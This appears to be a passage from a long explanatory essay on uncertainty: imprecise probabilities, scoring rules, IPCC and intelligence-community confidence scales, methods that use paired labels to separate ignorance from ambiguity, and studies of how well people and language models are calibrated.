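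Elga's argument is about how to act, so it is a weaker objection to reporting a set of probabilities than to acting on one. A forecaster can give an interval and let readers decide how to use it. But when someone has to make a single choice and can't learn more first, expected utility depends on the average probability, which an interval doesn't specify. Readers who get only "10% to 80%" will have to choose a number themselves, and they probably know less about the subject than the forecaster does.

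### When learning widens the interval

Suppose someone tosses both coins behind a screen and tells you only whether they landed the same way up. Before you hear the answer, your probability that the fair coin landed heads is exactly 50%. If you hear "the same" and the unseen coin's chance of heads is q, the probability becomes

$$\frac{\tfrac12 q}{\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q)} = q.$$

Your set includes every q from 0% to 100%, so your opinion about the fair coin now covers the whole range too. If you hear "different", the probability is 1 − q, which covers the same range. Either way, your opinion goes from a precise 50% to completely vague. This is called *dilation*, and the philosopher Roger White used a similar case in 2010 to argue against sets. He asked why your interval isn't 0% to 100% now if you already know it will be in a minute.

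One reply is that each committee member is reasoning correctly. Someone who thought the unseen coin was 90% likely to land heads should take "the same" as good evidence that the fair coin landed heads, and someone who thought it was 10% likely should take it as good evidence of tails. The members disagree only because the answer linked the fair coin to something they already disagreed about. Another reply is that "the same" and "different" lead to different sets, even though the two intervals look alike, because a member who says 90% after one answer would say 10% after the other.

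The widening also reflects a real change in what you know. Now that you've heard the answer, finding out how the unseen coin was biased would tell you something about the fair one, which it wouldn't have done before. Some of your known ambiguity has therefore become ignorance. With an even spread, your average would still be 50%, but it would be less resilient.

Dilation still causes trouble for people who judge bets by the worst probability in the set. A dollar ticket on the fair coin was worth 50 cents to them, but after either answer it is worth nothing, so they would pay not to hear the answer, much like people who follow Ellsberg's rule. A reader who sees the wide interval may also conclude that the forecaster has less evidence than before, when she has more.

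### Why no score rewards an honest interval

The Brier score gives a forecaster a reason to state the probability she believes. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane proved that no strictly proper score of this kind exists for sets of probabilities. Singh, Chau and Muandet prove a closely related result in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025). They call a score proper if the honest report's expected score is at least as good as any other report's under every probability in the forecaster's set. They show that any such score must be the same whatever she reports.

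The coins show why. Someone who knows nothing about the unseen coin should report "0% to 100%". Her set of probabilities includes both 0% and 100%, so for honesty to be best under every probability in the set, this report must score at least as well as any other whether the coin lands heads or tails. But then someone who knows that a coin is fair could also report "0% to 100%" and never score worse than with "50%". For honesty to be best for him too, "50%" must score at least as well on average, which is possible only if the two reports get the same score whichever way the coin lands.

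In *Scoring imprecise credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler use the 2012 theorem to argue that Joyce can't keep both his view that rational beliefs aim at accuracy and his view that sets of probabilities are often the right response to evidence.

Singh and colleagues get around the problem by involving the person who will use the forecast. The user announces that, after seeing the report, she will randomly choose how to weight the interval's two ends, combine them into a single number, and score it. A forecaster then does best by reporting both ends honestly, but only if she applies the same weighting to her own probabilities when judging how well she will score. A forecaster who privately settles on 50% would do best by giving 50% as both ends, and the user could not tell from the score how little she knew.

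Spreads face a similar problem. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, ask whether any loss function could train a system to report its spread honestly when each case has only one outcome. Let L(R, y) be the loss for reporting the spread R when the outcome is y, and let q̄ be the average of the spread that the forecaster really believes. Her expected loss is

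$$\bar q\,L(R,1) + (1-\bar q)\,L(R,0).$$

The average is the only part of a forecaster's belief that affects her expected loss. That average is 50% both for a coin she knows is fair and for one she has never seen, so the same reports are best in both cases, whatever the loss function. According to the paper's main theorem, if either of two conditions holds, no loss is even proper. This seems too strong, because the Brier score of the average meets the first condition and is proper, although it ignores the spread of the belief.

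Some loss functions penalize a wide spread. The Brier score averaged over the whole spread equals the Brier score of the average probability plus the variance of the spread. An honest report on the unseen coin therefore receives a loss of 0.333 per toss, while a report that falsely claims to know the coin is fair receives 0.25. Developers have tried to correct this by adding a bonus for wide spreads, but the width the system learns then depends partly on the size of the bonus they chose.

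So when each case has only one outcome, a system can't be trained to be honest about how much it knows in the way it can be trained to be honest about the probability. Repeated outcomes help. If someone will toss the same coin twice, you can ask the system for the probability that the two tosses match, which is 50% for the fair coin and 67% for the unseen one. This is an ordinary forecast, so the Brier score rewards an honest answer.

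### Two scales in practice

Climate scientists and intelligence analysts rarely see repeated outcomes, so they judge how much they know and report it on a separate scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gave its authors guidance in 2010 that it also used for its sixth assessment. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They combine the two ratings into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. The IPCC warns against reading these levels as probabilities, for which it has separate terms.

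US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203. Under its 2015 text, analysts should explain both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgment. Their confidence may depend on the quantity and quality of their sources and how well they understand the topic. The directive also defines likelihood terms, but with different numbers.

| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
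|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

An event with a 60% chance is "likely" in an intelligence report and "about as likely as not" in a climate report. An analyst using either system could give both of our coins a roughly even chance but distinguish them by stating high confidence for one and low confidence for the other.

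The directive forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. Someone who reads "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" could easily remember only "high". The IPCC lets authors omit the confidence level when they give a probability and their confidence is high or very high. This saves space, but a reader who doesn't know the rule can't tell whether the omission was deliberate.

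In survey experiments published in 2018, Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser tested whether decision makers use the extra information. They split confidence into the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate might change with new information. Each of the three separately affected how national security professionals judged high-stakes decisions. But readers can't tell from the bare label "low confidence" which of the three is the problem, and only the last directly shows whether it might be worth waiting for more information.

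### What readers make of the words

People disagree about the likelihood words too. In a study across 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that members of the public read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought readers' interpretations closer to the official meanings.

Frederick Mosteller and Cleo Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 probability expressions. People agreed fairly well on what most of them meant, but some took "possible" to mean a probability near zero and others took it to mean about 50%. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) used these results to test 19 language models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions in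 the same order as people do, but on average gave higher numbers for all except "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

The probabilities people assign to "likely" and "unlikely" add up to only 85%, whereas the models' add up to about 96%. The total should be 100%, so the models are more consistent than people, but that doesn't help if a reader takes "unlikely" to mean a lower probability than the model meant. In another test, a model chose a word for a given number and later converted the word back into a number. Frontier models were mostly consistent, but a few models did no better than chance.

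These tests used the words alone, but in real use the content of the statement matters too. Petridis and colleagues cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, who found that models read the same expression as a higher probability when it was attached to a statement the models believed. The effect was much smaller in people.

A phrase such as "likely" doesn't stand for a single probability, so Wang, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty*, treat each phrase as a distribution over probabilities. They fitted the distributions to a survey of how radiologists interpret these phrases, and collected 2,662 pairs of chest X-ray and CT reports to check the X-ray readings against the more detailed scans. Their method corrects miscalibration by recommending changes in wording, such as replacing 30% of a radiologist's uses of "likely" with "maybe".

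This kind of spread doesn't show how much the speaker knows. Wang and colleagues suggest a curve for "maybe" that is the same as the one you would have for the unseen coin after one head and one tail. But the coin's curve is wide because you have seen only two tosses, while the curve for "maybe" is wide because people use the word loosely. A radiologist who has studied a borderline scan may say "maybe" and mean precisely 50%. If she wrote "50%, and a CT scan would probably settle it", she would convey both the probability and the kind of uncertainty.

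Readers also infer confidence from features that weren't meant to convey it, such as the length of an explanation. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' usual explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The researchers then reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, using phrases that ranged from unsure to sure. People's estimates moved closer to the models' own confidence, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

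## Can data show which kind of uncertainty a system has?

Suppose a model gives each patient in a group a 50% chance of needing a cast, and the hospital records one doctor's verdict on each patient's X-ray. The scans might all be borderline, or they might be an even mix of clear positives and clear negatives that the model can't tell apart. In either case, about half of the verdicts will be "cast". As long as no scan appears twice, the two records will look the same, even with a million more patients.

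Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, proposes a test of reported ignorance that needs only one label (here, one verdict) per case. Among cases with the same reported spread of probabilities, the event should happen as often as the average of that spread. The test can catch some errors, such as when a model's wide spreads average 50% but 70% of those scans need casts. But Hoarau proves that if a model passes, the width of its spread doesn't help predict the outcome once the average is known. For the hospital's scans, a model could put all its weight on 50%, or half on 0% and half on 100%, and pass either way.

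With one label per case, then, developers have to rely on assumptions. A common method is to train several networks, called an *ensemble*, and treat their disagreement as a measure of ignorance. This assumes that the networks will disagree where they are wrong. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) shows that when none of the networks can fit the true pattern, plenty of data can lead them all to the same wrong answer, and the measured ignorance is then close to zero.

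### What a second label adds

If a second doctor reads each scan without seeing the first doctor's verdict, we can record each pair of verdicts as two digits, with 1 for "cast" and 0 for "no cast". On borderline scans, the two verdicts are like separate coin tosses, so 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally common. On clear scans, the doctors agree, so only 00 and 11 occur. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that this makes the two situations easy to tell apart.

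There are also cases in between. Suppose each doctor says "cast" with probability 0.9 for half of the scans and 0.1 for the other half. Both doctors will say "cast" on 81% of the first half and 1% of the second, or 41% of all scans.

| Scans given 50% | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Known ambiguity | Ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All borderline | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half at 0.9, half at 0.1 | 41% | 9% | 9% | 41% | 0.09 | 0.16 |
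| Half clearly "cast", half clearly not | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |

To get the last two columns, let q be the probability that a doctor would say "cast" for a given scan. If the doctors judge independently, both say "cast" with probability q². Averaged over the group, the share of 11 pairs is therefore E[q²]. The share of all verdicts that are "cast", the base rate, is E[q]. The ignorance is the variance of q, so

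$$\text{Var}(q) = \mathbb{E}[q^2] - \mathbb{E}[q]^2 = (\text{share of 11 pairs}) - (\text{base rate})^2.$$

In the mixed case this is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. The known ambiguity, E[q(1 − q)], is the share of 01 pairs, which is 0.09. We can calculate both without knowing q for any scan or what distinguishes the two halves.

Unlike a search for hidden differences between cases, this test can therefore support a claim of known ambiguity as well as one of ignorance. It doesn't need many pairs. With 100 scans from any of the three groups, the standard error of the estimated ignorance is at most about 0.025. But the result applies only to the group, so you can't use it to identify the clear scans.

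The second label has to be a new one. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) applies the pair method to numerical predictions and shows that a model trained to predict pairs can recover only the total uncertainty if its data has one label per case. If you count each doctor's verdict twice, for example, every pair is 00 or 11, so the formula gives an ignorance of 0.25 even if all the scans are borderline.

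### The same split in bits

Entropy can replace variance as the measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no event with probability q, the entropy is

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q),$$

which is 1 bit at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The split then becomes

$$\underbrace{H(\mathbb{E}[q])}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[H(q)]}_{\text{known ambiguity}} + \underbrace{H(\mathbb{E}[q]) - \mathbb{E}[H(q)]}_{\text{ignorance}}.$$

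In the mixed case, the average probability is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. A scan at either 0.9 or 0.1 has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, which is the known ambiguity. The other 0.53 bits are ignorance, the average amount you would learn about a verdict by finding out which half the scan belongs to. Ignorance is 53% of the total in bits but 64% by variance, so anyone who says a system's uncertainty is two-thirds ignorance should also say how they measured it.

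Two verdicts per scan are not enough to work out how many bits of the uncertainty are known ambiguity. Suppose that in another group, 36% of the scans are borderline, 32% clearly show that the patient needs a cast and 32% clearly show that the patient doesn't. The four pairs of verdicts occur in the same proportions as in the mixed case, so the variance is again 0.16. But known ambiguity averages 0.36 bits per scan instead of 0.47, because only the borderline scans contribute any, at one bit each. A third doctor wouldn't help, because all three would agree on 73% of the scans in both groups. Four doctors would split two against two on 4.9% of the scans in the mixed case and on 13.5% in the new group.

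### Looking at another expert's answer

A hospital would usually want to know how much of the uncertainty about a new scan comes from ignorance before any doctor has read it. Johnson and colleagues train a model to predict two experts' answers to the same question, giving it the first answer before it predicts the second. They compare this to a student peeking at someone else's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know. If the model has correctly identified a scan as borderline, the first doctor's verdict won't help it predict the second. But if the scan is clear and the model can't interpret it, it can predict the second verdict from the first.

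Let p(1) be the model's probability of "cast", and p(1 | 1) its probability that the second doctor says "cast" once it has seen the first do so. The ignorance is

$$p(1)\,\big(p(1 \mid 1) - p(1)\big).$$

In the mixed case, p(1 | 1) is 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, so this is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, the same as before. No expert is needed when the model is in use, because the model can be given its own answer as if it were the first expert's.

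Johnson and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions about pairs of answers to the same question are calibrated, its estimates of its own ignorance are correct on average over the cases it can't tell apart. A pair of answers can be observed, like two tosses of the same coin, so developers can train the model to predict pairs with a proper scoring rule.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs of objects such as trucks and deer. At least 50 people labeled each picture, and the models had to predict what share of people would choose each label. In a harder version, the researchers scrambled the middle of each picture and added extra classes to make the labels more random. The table compares each method's estimate of its ignorance with the actual squared error of its probabilities, summed over all classes.

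| Method | Estimate | Actual | Estimate, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Same type of network, trained on pairs | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Improved network, trained on pairs | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The ensemble's actual error nearly tripled in the harder version, but its estimate of that error didn't change. The networks trained on pairs gave estimates much closer to their actual error in both versions.

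The method also works when there are many correct answers, as Johnson and colleagues showed by training a small language model to make true statements about the digits of pi. The model hadn't learned the 2,506th digit. It gave "That's spelled S E V E N" a probability of 0.2% and "That's an even number" a probability of 2.5%. Both are low partly because there are many other ways to comment on a digit. Johnson and colleagues then gave the model each statement as if one expert had just made it, and the probability of a second expert repeating it rose to 2.4% for "seven" and 4.8% for "even". Dividing each original probability by the new one gives a confidence of 0.09 for "seven" and 0.53 for "even", close to the actual chances of 0.1 and 0.5 for a random digit.

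Filtering out statements with low confidence left as few false ones as ranking them by probability did, or fewer. This confidence should never exceed 1, but it sometimes did, occasionally by a factor of 10,000 or more, which shows that the model's predictions about pairs were not fully calibrated. Values above 1 tended to occur when the first statement was garbled.

In another test, a model learned to imitate experts who knew which part of a frozen lake was unsafe to cross, but the model could see the unsafe part only half the time. Simple imitation would have led it to cross at random when it couldn't see the danger. With the confidence filter, it took the shortcut across the lake only when it could see the unsafe part, and otherwise went around.

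### Matching the whole spread

Pairs give only the average and variance of the true probabilities, but higher-order calibration requires the model's distribution over probabilities to match the full distribution of the true ones. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that when the two distributions match, the model's estimates of ignorance and known ambiguity are both correct. If known ambiguity is measured by entropy, ignorance is the average KL divergence of the true probabilities from their mean. The theorem requires no assumptions about how the data arise.

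The converse is also true, but only if the estimates of known ambiguity are right for every measure of uncertainty in a large family, not just for entropy. For example, a model that was certain of "cast" for scans that clearly showed the opposite would be wrong about every patient, even though it would be right that the scans contained no known ambiguity.

Checking the whole spread would require knowing each case's true probability, q, but k independent labels per case allow a partial check because they give the averages of q, q² and so on up to qᵏ. Two labels per case are therefore enough to split the variance, but splitting the entropy precisely takes more. For yes-or-no questions, a model that perfectly matches data with k labels per case can still be wrong about the spread by an average of up to 1/(2√k). This limit is 25 percentage points with four labels per case and 5 points with 100.

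Treating the share of "cast" verdicts on each scan as its true probability is particularly misleading when there are few labels per scan. If every scan is borderline, two doctors will produce shares of 0% on a quarter of the scans, 50% on half and 100% on a quarter. These shares have a variance of 0.125, although the pair formula correctly gives an ignorance of zero. In simulations where the true probabilities were known, Dai and colleagues found that predictions could fit the labels well and still be far from the true spread when each case had few labels.

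Ahdritz and colleagues tested a simple way to add a spread to an existing image classifier. They grouped the CIFAR-10H pictures by the classifier's preferred label and its confidence in that label. They then collected k labels for each picture in a sample, and used the mixture of results in each group as the prediction for every picture in that group.

| Labels per picture | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
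|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in known ambiguity | 0.501 | 0.307 | 0.158 | 0.088 | 0.026 |

An ensemble of eight networks, each trained on one label per picture, had an error of 0.308, about the same as this method with two labels. The classifier's accuracy stayed at about 91% throughout, since the method changes only the reported uncertainty.

On FER+, a set of about 36,000 pictures of faces, each with emotion labels from ten people, the error fell from 0.615 with one label to 0.139 with four and 0.041 with ten. The last figure is probably too favorable, because the "true" ambiguity of each face also came from only ten labels. Ten people tend to miss some of the disagreement in a larger population, so the prediction and the reference err in the same direction.

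The pictures with the highest proportion of ignorance mostly showed objects that people could easily identify, but that were closely cropped or seen from unusual angles. A developer could improve the classifier by adding similar pictures to its training data. The pictures with the most known ambiguity were mostly of poor quality.

Pairs can also correct a model's existing estimates of its ignorance. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble of 20 networks on only 24 examples. The networks' disagreement was almost unrelated to the true variance, with a correlation of 0.10. The researchers then used 20,000 pairs to learn the actual average and variance for each combination of values the ensemble reported. This raised the correlation to 0.74 and reduced the calibration error for the average and variance together from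 0.37 to 0.04.

They also simulated a clinic that could refer patients with a probability near 50% to specialists. Some patients were truly borderline, and referring them would lose 0.06 each. Others had a hidden condition that put their true probability at 12% or 88%, and referring them would gain about 0.23 each. With methods that corrected only the average probability, everyone looked borderline and the clinic referred almost nobody. With the corrected variance, the clinic did nearly as well as if it had known the true averages and variances. The uncorrected variance ranked the patients correctly but was too small, so a clinic that required an expected gain of more than about 0.06 to refer a patient would have missed everyone with the hidden condition.

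### When there is no good second label

Some outcomes happen only once. If a model gives a patient a 50% chance of surviving for five years, nobody can observe a second, independent five years for the same patient. Ahdritz and colleagues regard this limit as inherent to the task, because without a second outcome, a model that can't distinguish the patients in a group can't tell the two kinds of uncertainty apart. Asking two doctors for a prognosis would provide a pair of answers, but those answers would describe the doctors' opinions, not the patient's chances.

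Labels may also not be independent. Suppose every scan is borderline, but on 64% of them the second doctor has seen the first one's notes and repeats the verdict. The pairs will then be 41% 00, 9% 01, 9% 10 and 41% 11, exactly as in the mixed case. The formula will give an ignorance of 0.16, although the correct figure is zero. Doctors who learned the same mistaken rule can cause a similar error without communicating, because their agreement makes borderline scans look clear. Two answers from the same language model have this problem too, which is one reason the entropy of a model's answers can be a poor guide to what it knows.

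Labelers who don't know the answer cause the opposite error. If a scan would be clear to a specialist but two junior doctors can only guess, their verdicts will look random, and the formula will count the uncertainty as known ambiguity. Something like this may have happened with a CIFAR-10H picture of a cat held by a person. The picture doesn't look ambiguous, but its labelers disagreed, so the classifier's estimate of its known ambiguity was high. The pair test measures what the model could still learn from people like its labelers. To find out how ambiguous the scans themselves are, the hospital would need independent readings from the best radiologists it can find.

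## How well calibrated are people and language models?

When people say they are certain of a fact, they are often wrong. In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked volunteers general-knowledge questions and found that about one in five of the answers they were certain of were wrong. Volunteers were also overconfident when they gave odds instead of percentages. About one in a thousand answers given odds of 1,000 to 1 should be wrong, but more than one in ten were. Many volunteers were willing to bet money on their stated confidence.

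People are also overconfident when they estimate quantities. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked for ranges with a 98% chance of containing the true values of quantities such as annual US egg production. About 43% of the true values fell outside the ranges, when only 2% should have. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips covered these results in the 1982 update of their review, together with a pattern now called the *hard-easy effect*. Overconfidence is worst on hard questions, and it often turns into underconfidence on easy tests, where people get more than about 80% right. In one experiment, people judged whether children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53% of the time, hardly better than chance, but their average confidence was 68%.

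Part of this pattern may be statistical. Suppose someone gets 90% of one set of questions right and 50% of another set of the same size, but can't tell which set a question comes from. If she always states 70% confidence, she is perfectly calibrated overall but 20 points overconfident on the hard set and 20 points underconfident on the easy one. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) favor a similar explanation, that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and so falls by less than accuracy does when questions get harder.

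### What feedback teaches

Weather forecasters do much better. US rain forecasts were within about 3 percentage points of the observed frequencies by the late 1960s, and Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found similarly good calibration in Chicago in the 1970s. They also asked forecasters for temperature ranges that would have a 50% or 75% chance of containing the true temperature. The 50% ranges contained it 45% of the time, and the 75% ranges contained it 73% of the time.

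The usual explanation is that forecasters get quick feedback. They answer the same clearly defined question every day and soon find out what happened. Feedback helps other people too, but the improvement doesn't always carry over to other tasks. In 1980 Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave volunteers 11 sessions of 200 questions, with a detailed report on their calibration after each session. Almost all the improvement came after the first report. It carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. Alpert and Raiffa's volunteers also improved with feedback, but around 20% of the true values still fell outside their 98% ranges.

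Feedback can't be the whole explanation. The Salt Lake City forecasters of 1951 saw the weather every day and still overestimated the chance of rain. Doctors in a 1981 study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead did far worse. Of the patients they gave a nearly 90% chance of having pneumonia, only about 20% had it. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so the doctors' stated probabilities may partly reflect how bad each mistake would be.

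### Three measures of a model's confidence

If you ask a language model whether the Ob or the Lena is the longer river, you can measure its confidence in three ways:

- **Token probability** is the probability the model gives to "Ob" as the next token, or to the letter A if "Ob" is option A.
- **Agreement across samples** is the share of answers that name the Ob, in whatever words, when you ask the same question many times.
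- **Stated confidence** is the number the model writes when you ask how sure it is.

The three can differ for the same answer, and one can be well calibrated when another is not. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies arises because they measure different ones or test models at different stages of training. A *base model* has learned only to predict the next token of text. Developers then use *post-training* to make it follow instructions and give answers that people or automatic graders prefer.

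The early results were mainly about token probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, found that large models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the lettered options of multiple-choice questions, and that larger models were better calibrated. Calibration got worse when the researchers replaced one option with "none of the above". They also had a model propose an answer and then give the probability that it was true, which the largest models did fairly well.

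OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that post-training could undo this. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the ECE of the model's token probabilities was 0.007 before post-training and 0.074 afterwards. Later that year, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, Katherine Tian and colleagues suggested asking models to state their confidence instead. They found that in post-trained models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than answer probabilities estimated from repeated samples, often cutting the ECE by about half.

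### Calibration over meanings

A token probability is hard to interpret when the answer is a full sentence, because a model can express the same answer in many ways. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore asked each question 50 times, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%.

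Researchers ran more than 650 tests on models with between half a billion and about 70 billion parameters, using trivia and mathematics questions. Base models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated. Size made little difference to calibration, and even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated, although they got far fewer answers right.

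Nobody had trained these models to be calibrated over meanings, so Nakkiran and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training objective. The penalty in training is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct text. Suppose that on some group of questions, a model puts 70% of its probability on its favorite answer but is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% to 60%, and scaling up the alternatives to match, would reduce the average penalty by

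$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.4\,\ln\frac{0.4}{0.3} \approx 0.023.$$

A well-trained base model should already have made such an easy improvement. But a model writes its answer one token at a time, so to make this improvement it needs an internal estimate of how often it will end up saying "Paris" before it writes the first word. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the link between calibration and this kind of improvement, but give only partial arguments that training finds the improvement.

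The explanation predicts that calibration can fail in two situations, and in the experiments it failed in both. One is post-training that rewards preferred answers instead of penalizing improbable text. Among three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the base model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both fairly well calibrated, but a version further trained on which of two answers people or graders preferred was badly miscalibrated.

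The other is chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model can't predict its final answer before it has done the work. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics problems were underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right total and the other 20 make different mistakes, the most common answer is right, but only 60% of the attempts agree on it. Post-trained models that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems, but overconfident on harder ones.

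To test the explanation more directly, the researchers trained a small add-on to predict the spread of a model's own answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were better calibrated. Even good calibration of this kind is of limited use to someone who asks a question once, because measuring it takes many samples and it concerns the most common answer, which the user may not get.

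### Stated confidence on hard questions

In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 11 models, most released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. Like people, they were overconfident on hard tests, such as logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, and mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions.

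To test whether models respond to visible differences in difficulty, the researchers built LifeEval. The model receives a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and estimates how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables give the correct probability, so, as in the simulated cases of Dai and colleagues, nobody has to estimate it from outcomes. The task is obviously harder with a one-year margin than with a 20-year one.

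| Margin | Average stated confidence | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The actual probability rose by 82 points, but the stated confidence rose by only 46. This pattern would be understandable in someone who couldn't tell hard questions from easy ones, but here the question included the margin.

The five models that reason at length before answering were much better calibrated than the six that don't. Their average correlation between stated confidence and actual probability was 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others, and their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037, compared with 0.150. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, stated almost 80% confidence on average when its guesses had a 53% chance of being right. More than 90% of the confidence levels stated by the models without reasoning were multiples of 5%, which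 people also tend to use.

### Small open models

Stated confidence can be far less well calibrated in models small enough to run on a laptop. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on difficult questions with ten options each.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE of token probability | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
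| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 26% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Mistral-7B | 28% | 0.125 | 0.707 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29% | 0.192 | 0.608 |

Stated confidence was 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy, and 25 to 60 points higher than token probability for the same answers. So a model could report that it was nearly sure when its token probabilities indicated that it was close to guessing. Tian and colleagues found the opposite in larger models, but the result depends on the task. On four easier sets of questions, the two measures had similar errors, or stated confidence did better.

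Some of these numbers also depend on how researchers collect them. With one wording of the instructions, Mistral-7B almost never gave a readable confidence on three of the five sets of questions. Rescaling the probabilities of the valid answer letters to add up to 100% changed the ECE of the token probabilities by an average of 0.149.

How reliable a model's confidence is also depends on the language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) compared English with 16 African languages, using professionally translated exam questions and seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The AUROC of token probability was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages, where 0.5 is chance. Stated confidence was worse calibrated than token probability in the African languages, but not in English.

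The models also got fewer questions right in the African languages, and confidence ranks answers less well on hard questions in any language. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that accuracy was the same as in the African languages, the gap in AUROC nearly vanished. Among questions that were equally difficult in English, most of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages. So we can't tell from the data whether the confidence itself is worse or the questions are harder for the models. The difference may not matter to a user. To keep a model's error rate as low as it was in English, the user would have to accept only 7.6% of its answers in the African languages and pass the rest to a person. Recalibration lowered the ECE but didn't raise that share, because it didn't change the order of the answers.

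### Do models act on their confidence?

A model's token probabilities could be informative without affecting its behavior. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested whether these probabilities predict when a model will abstain. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded its token probabilities, which they recalibrated using other questions. They then asked the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option, to decline.

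GPT-4o declined 57% of the time. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline, with about ten times the effect of a question's difficulty or topic. The model was equally likely to answer or decline at about 77% confidence, but it did not apply this threshold strictly, and its accuracy rose only from 63.7% on all the questions to 69.1% on those it answered. Its token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.90, so answering the same number of questions, but only those with the highest confidence, would probably have raised its accuracy to over 90%.

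To test for cause and effect, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They compared its activity on questions where it strongly favored an answer over declining with its activity on questions where it barely did, then added or subtracted the difference while giving it 500 new questions. The model declined 66.5% of the questions at the strongest setting in one direction and 7.0% at the strongest setting in the other. Most of the effect came from a shift in probability between the answers and the option to decline, and about a quarter came from a change in the threshold. It is not very surprising that the probability shift mattered most, because the researchers had defined confidence here as the margin between answering and declining.

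Stated confidence, which the researchers collected separately, also helped predict when each of the four models in the study would decline to answer, even after accounting for token probability. It was worse than token probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. This suggests that each measure captures only part of the internal information a model uses when it declines.

### Leading models in 2026

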